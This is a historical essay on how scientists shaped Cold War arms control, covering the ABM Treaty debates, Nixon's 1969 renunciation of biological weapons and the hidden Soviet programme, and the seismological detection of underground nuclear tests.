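Much of the strategic thinking came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician there, studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack, and this vulnerability became RAND's main concern. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at both RAND and Harvard, used game theory to show how enemies could make each other safer through reciprocal steps.

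Many of the physicists worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had not always opposed defences. According to Adler, Project Charles, an early air defence study that recruited twenty or more MIT physicists, concluded that the United States could and should defend itself against Soviet bombers. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, changed his mind in 1957 while running the staff of a government study on surviving a nuclear attack. He decided that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match it.

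In the autumn of 1960, the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. An enlarged edition came out as a book early in 1961, and its printing of 20,000 copies sold out. Unlike advocates of disarmament, who wanted to get rid of the weapons, most contributors wanted to make deterrence safer.

The arms control experts had better access to presidents than Oppenheimer's committee had. President Dwight Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House in 1957, and its first members included Rabi, Bethe and York. John F. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon. Most senior officers found the new theories odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and should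 not defend American cities even if it learned how to.

Adler calls the community an aggregation of factions that shared common ground against their rivals. Such a group is less cohesive than the kind Cross considers most important. Their common ground was enough to get the idea into government, but some members later fell out over missile defence.

### Taking the case to Soviet scientists

The Americans also had to interest the Soviets. They could do so at the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings of scientists named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957. Pugwash was an early example of Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states, who often report back to their governments. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann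 presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group led by Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, met for ten years from 1965.

The Soviet side was slow to agree. In October 1964 the retired general Nikolai Talensky argued in a Moscow journal that missile defences were purely defensive and could only hinder an aggressor. The next month the Soviet army paraded an interceptor called Galosh through Moscow. Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist whom Adler cites, noted that Western participants in East-West exchanges often expected to persuade their Eastern counterparts with logic.

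### McNamara at Glassboro

By the end of 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to build an American missile defence system. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum from McNamara to the president, reported that the Soviet Union was installing a defence around Moscow and perhaps a second type elsewhere. The second type turned out to be for shooting down aircraft, which shows how planners assume the worst about a rival's defences. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had settled most of the defence budget by 6 December but still disagreed on five major issues, including missile defence.

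McNamara then called in the scientists. The attendance list in the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* includes all four men who had served as presidential science adviser since 1957 and all three who had directed research at the Pentagon. York, who attended, recalled that nobody dissented when the group advised against trying to defend the population from a Soviet attack. They differed somewhat over a smaller system against China. Johnson put off deployment and sought talks with Moscow, but the delay lasted only a few months. This is still probably the clearest American case of experts affecting a decision, since the chiefs wanted to go ahead and the president was undecided.

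In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin had already complained that a speech by McNamara comparing the costs of offence and defence took a commercial approach to the subject. Johnson explained that he wanted to limit offensive weapons as well as defensive ones. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin replied that he was "still shocked" by the claim that offensive weapons were cheaper. McNamara made his case over lunch, in front of both delegations, but Kosygin did not accept it. McNamara later remembered him growing red in the face and insisting that defence was moral and offence immoral, whereas the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as merely bemused.

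That August, a Soviet diplomat gave an American official his view of the lunch, according to a record held by the National Security Archive. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, whose private talk with him had been much more convincing. He also said that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat couldn't dispute. The American took him to mean the Soviet military and concluded that the Soviet government had debated the issue for a long time. If the American was right, Soviet supporters of an agreement needed scientists who could answer the military's technical arguments.

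McNamara's own government wasn't persuaded either. In a speech on 18 September 1967, he warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons development and explained why a heavy defence against the Soviet Union would only provoke the Soviets to build more missiles. In the same speech, he announced a lighter system against China. President Johnson was under pressure from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Congress, and an election was a year away. The system, called Sentinel, was to have 15 sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii.

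### The physicists go public

In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat Sentinel. Sentinel's design made this possible. The American *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967) describes two nuclear-armed interceptors. The larger, Spartan, could destroy missiles in space, up to 280 nautical miles high and several hundred miles from its launch site. The smaller, Sprint, worked below 100,000 feet and had a range of up to 25 miles.

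Spartan intercepted warheads in space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker could release dozens of balloons for each real weapon, and the defender's radar could not reliably tell them apart. Clouds of fine wire can also hide warheads, and nuclear explosions, including those of the defender's own interceptors, can black out radar. The atmosphere slows light decoys and separates them from the warheads, but by then only Sprint can intercept in time. A Sprint site defending a radius of 25 miles covers just under 2,000 square miles, so the continental United States would need more than 1,500 sites even if none of their areas overlapped. Garwin and Bethe thought that China could also learn to use decoys and other countermeasures.

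Residents of several American suburbs also objected, because they did not want nuclear missiles nearby. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect missile silos. This answered part of the theoretical case against defences, since protecting silos makes a first strike less attractive. Scientists told Senate committees that Safeguard would protect the silos badly, because its few large radars were easier to destroy than the silos themselves.

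By this time most of the specialists who spoke in public opposed missile defence. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured it, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public or consulted part-time on defence were against it. But some founders of the field disagreed. Wohlstetter helped to organise support for Safeguard, as did Dean Acheson. Donald Brennan, who had edited the book version of the *Daedalus* issue, became a leading advocate of missile defence because he objected to keeping the peace by leaving whole populations hostage.

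On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment that would have stopped spending on Safeguard. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it.

The vote is the best evidence that the scientists' public campaign mattered, but other events contributed. In June 1968 the Senate had comfortably rejected an attempt to delay Sentinel, even though Garwin and Bethe's article had already appeared. Over the following year, opposition to the Vietnam War spread to other military programmes, a Republican president took office and angry suburban residents organised. The physicists gave senators respectable reasons to vote against a weapon, which many were by then looking for.

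### What the treaty limited

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The treaty they signed in 1972 allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one in a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each.

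Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A nationwide defence would need large radars that take years to build, so a state could hardly prepare one in secret. Verification was therefore a much easier problem than the one Acheson's consultants faced in 1946.

The treaty's preamble describes limits on missile defence as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". By signing, the Soviet Union endorsed the argument McNamara had made at Glassboro five years earlier. For Adler, this is how the ideas of a national group of experts became an international agreement. But preambles commit governments to little, and Nixon had his own reasons for accepting this one.

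A five-year agreement that accompanied the treaty froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The United States could keep 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry, so both countries could continue to add MIRVs.

### What Nixon wanted

Nixon wanted a missile defence so that he could trade it away. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles, and Nixon hoped that funding a defence would give him leverage to stop its build-up. He learned from the narrow Senate vote how hard it would be to get new nuclear programmes through Congress if Moscow did not sign an agreement. By late 1970 the talks had stalled, the war in Vietnam was going badly and his approach to China had yet to produce results, so he needed a success. The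 White House sped up the talks, and on 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would combine a treaty on defences with "certain measures" on offensive arms.

Nixon told Congress in 1972 that the agreements reduced the causes of fear for both peoples and limited a wasteful and dangerous arms race. Cameron says Nixon was adapting Schelling's arguments for a broader audience. In private, Nixon shared many of his critics' doubts. He believed that only American strength kept the world from becoming entirely communist, and he signed because Congress had left him no better deal. By the test Haas proposed, the speech is weak evidence of expert influence, because Nixon used the experts' reasons to defend a policy he had chosen on other grounds.

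The Nixon administration also kept competing in areas the agreements did not cover. It expected to have about 3,200 MIRV warheads when the five-year agreement expired in 1977, and it began work on a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber. John Maurer, whose work Cameron draws on, argues that this combination weakened domestic opposition to strategic weapons, capped Soviet numbers and moved the competition into technology, where the United States was strong. Cameron also cites Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that some American officials hoped to use the new weapons to limit damage in a nuclear war. Others wanted them because they thought allies and rivals still paid attention to the nuclear balance. Neither group had fully accepted that both sides should remain equally vulnerable.

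*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) offers a more general explanation of why such different people could support the treaty. People who blame war on groups that influence governments tend to want disarmament, those who blame the weapons themselves want stability, and those who blame hostile states want an advantage over them. Scholars and officials have never agreed on which view is right, so successful agreements have had to serve more than one purpose. Maurer thinks the ABM Treaty served all three. On this account, the arms control experts were part of a coalition and probably could not have won without its other members.

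Cameron's explanation attributes much of the outcome to Congress, where senators had criticised Safeguard for its cost and for technical faults they had learned about largely from scientists. The experts therefore had some influence on Nixon, but through domestic opposition, the third route described at the start, rather than by changing his view of what the United States gained from racing. The argument that persuaded the Senate was also narrower than the theory of stability, because a senator could vote against a defence that would not work without believing that a working one would be dangerous.

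Nixon's reasons for wanting a deal explain its timing and what it left out, but not why it dealt so thoroughly with missile defences. The Soviet government mattered more to that part of the deal. By 1970 Soviet negotiators were pressing for a treaty on missile defence alone, while the Americans were holding out for limits on offensive missiles in return.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

Soviet leaders were already losing enthusiasm for missile defence before the talks began. They had planned about 128 interceptors for the Moscow system but built only 64. Frank von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits Soviet scientists with helping to change their government's mind. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for this in *Unarmed Forces*, arguing that Soviet members of Pugwash accepted the American argument and took it to their leaders.

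Rani's 2022 study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, examined Evangelista's evidence claim by claim. She was fairly confident that the meetings had changed some participants' minds, but found only weak positive evidence that those participants then changed the government's position. She thought Soviet leaders were about as likely as not to have agreed to limits even if nobody had convinced them that defences were destabilising. She concluded that if the scientists had any effect, it was to give leaders another reason for a policy they were already strongly inclined to favour. She still calls the case a big win for Track II dialogue, which seems generous given how uncertain she was about the scientists' influence.

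The Soviet Union had plenty of other reasons to sign. Adler himself lists several in a note:

- Soviet leaders thought the Americans had a strong lead in technology, and saw that MIRVs were about to change the nuclear balance;
- they wanted formal equality with the United States, and better relations with the West;
- they hoped to spend some of the money they saved on the civilian economy.

A government that expects to lose a race in missile defence has good reason to ban it, whether or not it believes that defences lead rivals to build more missiles. Kosygin could have still believed that defence was moral and wanted to stop the Americans from building a better system. The dates fit this explanation. At the time of the Glassboro summit, the United States had no system under construction. In late June 1968, three days after the Senate voted to continue funding Sentinel, the Soviet foreign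 minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready for talks. Many in Washington took this as proof that the programme had led the Soviets to negotiate.

Three days is too short for such a cautious government to have reversed its policy, so the Soviet decision must have been in preparation earlier. Some scholars of Soviet military doctrine date a general rethinking to the end of 1966, and one dates its start to 1964 or 1965. Pugwash could therefore have contributed to the rethinking, but Sentinel came too late to have caused it. However, a change in doctrine is not the same as a decision to limit missile defence, and the Soviet government flatly refused such limits when McNamara proposed them in 1967.

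The two explanations are also compatible. Soviet leaders would have needed advice on whether interceptors could stop MIRVs, and scientists who had spent several years discussing the problem with Americans were well placed to give it. Fear of American technology could have motivated the leaders to seek a treaty, and the scientists could have given them reason to think that a race in defences was not worth running. To show that the advice was decisive, a historian would need Soviet records in which leaders used the scientists' arguments while still undecided. Such evidence is hard to find. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the conferences' privacy and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Kubbig (1998), working from sources that earlier scholars had not used systematically, credits the Pugwash scientists with breaking the ice between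 the two sides but finds limits to what they achieved.

Sebenius's objection about bargaining applies here too. Each government gave up something the other feared, and the deal might have appealed to both even without a shared theory. The theory may have helped them see that defences were worth trading.

### From the treaty to a new missile shield

The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office predicted that critics would call the permitted American defences worthless and say that the Soviets could use theirs against China, Britain and France. The United States finished its single site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it, while the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

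The treaty did less to slow the race in offensive missiles than the theory had predicted. Both countries continued to add strategic warheads into the 1980s, even though neither had a serious defence to overcome. Rani, who thinks Pugwash helped produce the treaty, describes missile defence as a bit of a side issue in slowing the arms race. Defenders of the treaty can argue that warhead numbers would have risen further without it, though nobody can test that. But the United States had justified MIRVs partly as a response to Soviet defences, and it kept installing them after the treaty removed that reason.

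President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a defence based partly in space strained the treaty, and Soviet scientists advised their government on how to respond. The treaty survived that dispute and the end of the Soviet Union. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

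At first, no arms race followed the American withdrawal from the treaty. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and the two countries continued to reduce their deployed warheads. The American missile defence was small, with 44 long-range interceptors by the end of 2017. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and blamed the American withdrawal. The arms control experts had predicted this reaction, but it came 16 years after the withdrawal, and Putin may have wanted the weapons anyway.

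In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome. Unlike the systems that followed Bush's withdrawal, it is meant to stop attacks by Russia and China as well as by smaller states, and it includes interceptors in space. Early that year a panel of the American Physical Society published a study finding that even a small number of North Korean missiles would be very hard to stop reliably. In May Trump put the shield's cost at $175 billion, and that summer Congress provided nearly $25 billion for it. By then Russia and China had issued a joint statement calling the plan deeply destabilising, much as McNamara had described missile defences to Kosygin in 1967.

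## Arguing that a weapon is not worth having: biological weapons, 1969

While the Senate was arguing over Safeguard in 1969, the Nixon administration was reviewing its biological weapons programme. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever the Soviet Union did. Scientists had told his government that these weapons were slow and unpredictable, that a country with nuclear missiles did not need them, and that poorer states would learn from American work on them how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but secretly expanded its own programme.

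### What the United States had in 1969

The American programme began during the Second World War. Scientists developed the weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the military tested them in Utah and the South Pacific, and an arsenal at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could mass-produce them. Some of the germs would kill most of their victims, while others would only make soldiers too ill to fight. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) puts the stock of anthrax at more than 200 pounds. Researchers had exposed volunteer soldiers to Q fever and released stand-in germs in the New York subway. Yet staff at the National Security Council found in 1969 that the government had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" to guide this work.

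Most of the public anger was about chemical weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near a testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas an aircraft had sprayed about 30 miles away. In Vietnam, American forces were spraying herbicides and had released about 7,000 tons of a strong tear gas, mostly to support ordinary attacks. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, expected the criticism to grow, so on 30 April 1969 he asked Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of both chemical and biological weapons.

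### Meselson's case against germ weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been making the case against biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer advising the government's arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick and asking why the army made anthrax there. The colonel showing him around said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to make it, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap substitute would help almost every other country more than it helped the United States.

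On the day Laird asked for his review, Meselson was testifying behind closed doors to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an edited version of his testimony the following January. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, Meselson explained that germs take one to a few days to make people ill, which makes them a poor battlefield weapon. Their effect also depends on the weather, on how long they survive in the air and on how well people resist infection, which scientists did not understand well. He said nobody knew whether an anthrax bomb would work.

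The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, had the missile defence debate in mind when he asked whether the Russians could get round the problem by attacking American cities with anthrax. Meselson replied that people would not begin to die for days, and that anthrax would not damage a single American missile. The United States could still destroy the Soviet Union, so he called these "ridiculous weapons" for a war between nuclear powers. Senator Stuart Symington pointed out that the Americans might not know who had attacked them. Meselson answered that an attacker could not count on that. He conceded that smaller attacks were more realistic, and that germ weapons had some advantages for countries without nuclear weapons.

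That September, during the government's review, he developed this last point in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969). He estimated that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people across several thousand square miles. Biological weapons that could threaten a large city were much simpler and cheaper to make than nuclear ones. If the new nuclear non-proliferation treaty worked, states that could not get nuclear weapons might turn to biological ones instead. None was thought to have done so yet, and he argued that America's main interest was to keep it that way.

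Meselson's two main claims, that germ weapons might not work and that poor countries will want them, seem to conflict. He could hold both because different states need different things from a weapon. A country with nuclear missiles gains little from a weapon whose results it cannot predict, but a country with no other way to threaten a city might accept the uncertainty.

Nuclear weapons also made it safer for the United States to give up biological weapons alone. In the payoff table, they raised the value of lone restraint well above zero, while the danger of spreading a cheap weapon lowered the value of racing. If both effects were large enough, restraint was the better choice even if the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, so Meselson's argument did not depend on trusting Moscow.

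However, his September paper asked for less than Nixon eventually did. It recommended joining the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty that banned using gas and germs in war but allowed countries to make and store them. The United States had proposed the treaty but never ratified it. The President's Science Advisory Committee went further in a study it finished that summer, recommending that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. On 22 October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Kissinger to support the committee's recommendations. He also urged Nixon to publicise any such decision widely, because people no longer believed what the government said about the subject.

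### How the Pentagon answered

The Pentagon was slow to contribute to the review, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a U.S. State Department guide to the official records. Laird insisted that officials stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two separate programmes. The distinction was technically sound, and it also allowed him to give up biological weapons without giving up nerve gas.

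By November, Laird wanted to keep only biological research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and the State Department's political-military staff recommended backing him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive capability as well, partly to deter a Soviet germ attack and partly as insurance against a Soviet breakthrough. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002) examines how the administration reached its decision, and a 2009 case study by Tucker and Erin Mahan returns to the dispute.

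Weapons that only made people ill had the most plausible military use. Meselson accepted that they might help if unprotected enemy troops had trapped a large American force, since an outbreak could slow the enemy long enough for reinforcements to arrive. But nobody could rule out that such a weapon would kill large numbers of people, or make too few of them ill. The facilities that made it could also make lethal germs, so other countries would have little reason to believe that only nonlethal weapons were being made.

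The chiefs were defending weapons that their own services had hardly wanted. Meselson told Statecraft that planners needed to know how many aircraft to send, and could not calculate this without knowing how many germs it took to infect a person. Tests on volunteers had established that number for one disease, tularemia, but as far as he knew the Air Force still did not buy the weapon. He thought the chiefs opposed giving up anything on principle, probably because they saw any ban as a bad precedent.

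Meselson probably exaggerated the military's lack of interest. He told Statecraft that he did not think the military had ever standardised a biological weapon, but in an earlier interview for PBS's *Plague War* he said that it had, meaning that weapons were ready for use. The weapons were also more effective than the public debate suggested. Tucker wrote in *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret field trials had shown they could kill on a mass scale. He thought Nixon's renunciation was partly an attempt to mislead other countries into thinking that the weapons had little military value.

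The trials weakened the claim that biological weapons would not work. But they strengthened the argument for discouraging other countries from acquiring them, and the United States still had its nuclear weapons.

### Nixon's decision and the convention

The National Security Council discussed the review on 18 November. A week later Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those that only made people ill, and limited research to defence. He said they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, but he kept the chemical stockpile and continued using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded the decisions, began by dropping the combined term for chemical and biological warfare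 that Laird disliked.

Nixon seems to have believed at least part of the argument he gave in public. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon telling him that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Meselson had made the same point to the senators, though a president with a large nuclear arsenal might have reached that conclusion on his own.

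The announcement did not say what would happen to toxins, which are poisons that living things make but chemists can sometimes synthesise. The army had 23,000 cartridges containing botulinum toxin, along with a few hundred pounds of another toxin that made people ill. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using toxins however they were made. Laird was willing to give up only those that came from living organisms, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all.

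Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, and in February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section had mattered to the president. That section drew on a newspaper editorial asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas but accept botulism. If Meselson remembers this correctly, his clearest success came from a warning about the president's credibility rather than from his technical analysis.

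Britain had already proposed a treaty covering biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons and toxins, but allowed work for medical, protective and other peaceful purposes.

The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The argument that biological weapons offered a nuclear power almost nothing had made this weakness easier to accept, because it made a Soviet violation seem less dangerous to the United States.

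### Why the Soviet Union carried on

The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the convention, its leaders approved a much larger programme and hid part of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and tried to engineer germs that medicines could not stop.

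In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible for years, but later led the investigation that disproved it. His initial view shows how hard it was for even a leading specialist to detect a violation from outside.

The Soviet military seems to have thought it would not be caught. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote that the military opposed giving up biological weapons but did not mind signing the convention, since without international controls nobody would know what it did. This is one man's account, but it fits the technical facts. The same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons and fits in a small building, so satellites could not check this treaty as they checked the limits on missile defence.

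A treaty without verification can still give cautious officials an argument against a secret weapons programme. Meselson told Statecraft about a Soviet negotiator who imagined a committee discussing whether to start one, where someone from the foreign ministry could ask what would happen if the other side found out. Such objections did not stop the Soviet programme, although fear of exposure may have made its leaders work harder to hide it.

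Soviet officials also said they did not believe the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after emigrating that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. They had some reason for suspicion. Wampler notes that defensive research left room to investigate offensive uses, and that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

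Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. But Congress exposed the CIA's stock in 1975, after Soviet leaders had approved the expansion, so the exposure can only have strengthened suspicions they already had. In 2000 Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested an earlier cause. He reported that American intelligence had deliberately fed Moscow false information about a continuing American biological programme. If he was right, one part of the American government was undermining another's attempt to set an example. The evidence is incomplete, however, and what officials told Biopreparat's staff may not be what Soviet leaders believed when they approved the expansion.

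Soviet scientists also influenced their government's decision, but unlike their American counterparts, they argued for the weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas emphasise the role of Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, who argued that new methods in genetics could produce much better weapons and that the country was falling behind. Decades of political interference had damaged Soviet genetics, and military money offered a way to rebuild it, so Ovchinnikov had reason to recommend the programme whatever he thought of the weapons.

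His argument also shows a weakness in calling a weapon unreliable. Meselson was describing what germs could do in 1969, and an ambitious scientist might see their unpredictability as a problem to solve. The argument that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack did not depend on the state of biology in the same way. It applied to the Soviet Union as much as to the United States, but no scientist with Meselson's views is known to have had similar access to Soviet leaders.

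The United States therefore held back alone, but this seems to have done it little harm. The Soviet Union never used its new weapons against the United States, which still had its nuclear forces. Meselson had been right that his country could manage without biological weapons, but American restraint did not lead the Soviet Union to stop its own program.

Verification remained a problem after the Soviet Union collapsed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a later draft agreement that would have allowed visits to randomly chosen facilities and short-notice investigations. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters, create false confidence and burden American drug companies.

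### How much the scientists changed

The argument was not enough on its own. Meselson had used much the same one since 1963 without getting the weapons banned. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, was too busy to look into it. In 1967 Meselson and his colleagues sent Johnson a petition signed by about 5,000 scientists, but that did not change the policy either. By 1969, however, the protests had grown, Britain was proposing a treaty, and Meselson's friend Kissinger was in the White House.

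The protests explain the timing better than the science does. Laird asked for the review because he expected criticism, and Nixon was looking for ways to appear as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it. Biological weapons were also easy to give up, because the armed services had little use for them. Nixon kept tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, even though they provoked more of the anger.

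But public anger about chemicals did not require Nixon to destroy his biological weapons. He could have ratified the Geneva Protocol, promised not to use germs first and kept the stocks. The option he chose closely matched what his science advisers had recommended to him that summer, while the government still had no settled policy. The Meselson Archive also shows contact with the officials running the review, listing a July 1969 letter from Michael Guhin, of Kissinger's staff, to Meselson about his proposed paper on the protocol.

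The scientists therefore probably made the renunciation more complete than it would otherwise have been, and they may have given Laird and Kissinger better reasons to overrule the Joint Chiefs. It is harder to show that they changed the president's mind, because there is no known record of Nixon defending biological weapons before he heard their arguments. Laird might have recommended much the same policy without them, since it removed a political problem and protected the chemical programme.

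Meselson mainly wanted to stop other countries from acquiring a cheap weapon, and the results were mixed. Iraq and South Africa developed biological weapons in the 1980s, but the weapons did not spread nearly as widely as he had feared. The convention and the American example may have helped, though many governments may simply have found, as the American services had, that they had little use for germ weapons. Meselson also worried that warning about the weapons could give people the idea of acquiring them. He told Statecraft that he had written mostly for private circulation, although the Bulletin had printed his view that germ weapons held advantages for poor countries just weeks after Nixon gave them up.

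## Seismologists, Soviet physicists and the end of the Cold War race, 1958 to 1988

The Biological Weapons Convention gave neither superpower a way to catch the other cheating. Negotiators trying to ban nuclear tests had run into the same problem in 1958 and asked seismologists to solve it. Over the next three decades seismologists learned to detect small underground explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and in 1986 a group of Americans set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. By then a few Soviet physicists also had a leader who regularly asked for their advice, which Oppenheimer's committee had lacked.

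### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A bomb exploding underground pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes rock outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others. P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, carry these movements through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. The first P-wave from an explosion should therefore lift the ground at every distant station, while the first from an earthquake should lower it at some.

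Experts relied on this difference in the 1950s, but it worked badly because P-waves often grow gradually out of background noise, so nobody can tell which way the ground moved first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe a better method that seismologists developed in the 1960s. It compares P-waves with surface waves, which spread over the ground like ripples on a pond. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves. In a 1971 study of Nevada, earthquakes had surface waves about six times as large as those of explosions with equally strong P-waves (a difference of 0.8 units on the logarithmic scale seismologists use, where one unit is a tenfold difference).

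Most earthquakes can't be mistaken for bombs, because they happen deeper than anyone can drill or too far out to sea. On these grounds, one group of seismologists could rule out explosions for 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 and above, and they could use surface waves to identify the rest.

A country might also try to hide a test in the signal from an earthquake. On 14 September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake just as the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about half a kiloton in Kazakhstan. The earthquake masked the test at the low frequencies that seismologists normally studied, but the explosion showed clearly when they filtered those frequencies out.

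### The Geneva experts and their network

Almost none of this was known when governments first needed it. Demand for a test ban had grown after 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific killed a Japanese fisherman and made several others seriously ill. Knopf (2018) concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that protest at home and abroad decided which kind of arms control came first. Eisenhower was willing to negotiate but preferred other proposals, and the protests led his administration to give a test ban priority.

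In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political question, but then agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The Soviet government regarded it as a formality on the way to a treaty and included a senior diplomat in its delegation. The Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and sent three scientists with a few junior diplomats as observers.

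The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder to detect, and the experts had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. The size of the monitoring network depended on how small a test it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts, which the Soviets would not accept. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

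The conference adopted a version of Penney's plan. The Soviets estimated that it would still leave 20 suspicious events a year to inspect on site, and the Americans estimated 100. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts left this question to their governments.

They had nonetheless agreed on a network that neither superpower had proposed. Eisenhower responded the next day by calling for formal negotiations and offering to stop testing for a year once they began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through large series of tests before the talks opened on 31 October, then mostly stopped testing until September 1961. The pause is good evidence that experts can speed up diplomacy, though Khrushchev had already offered in March to stop testing if the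 others did.

### Muffled explosions and bad estimates

In January 1959 the American negotiators announced that the network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five as the experts had thought. They based this on data from new tests in Nevada. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number turned out to be about zero.

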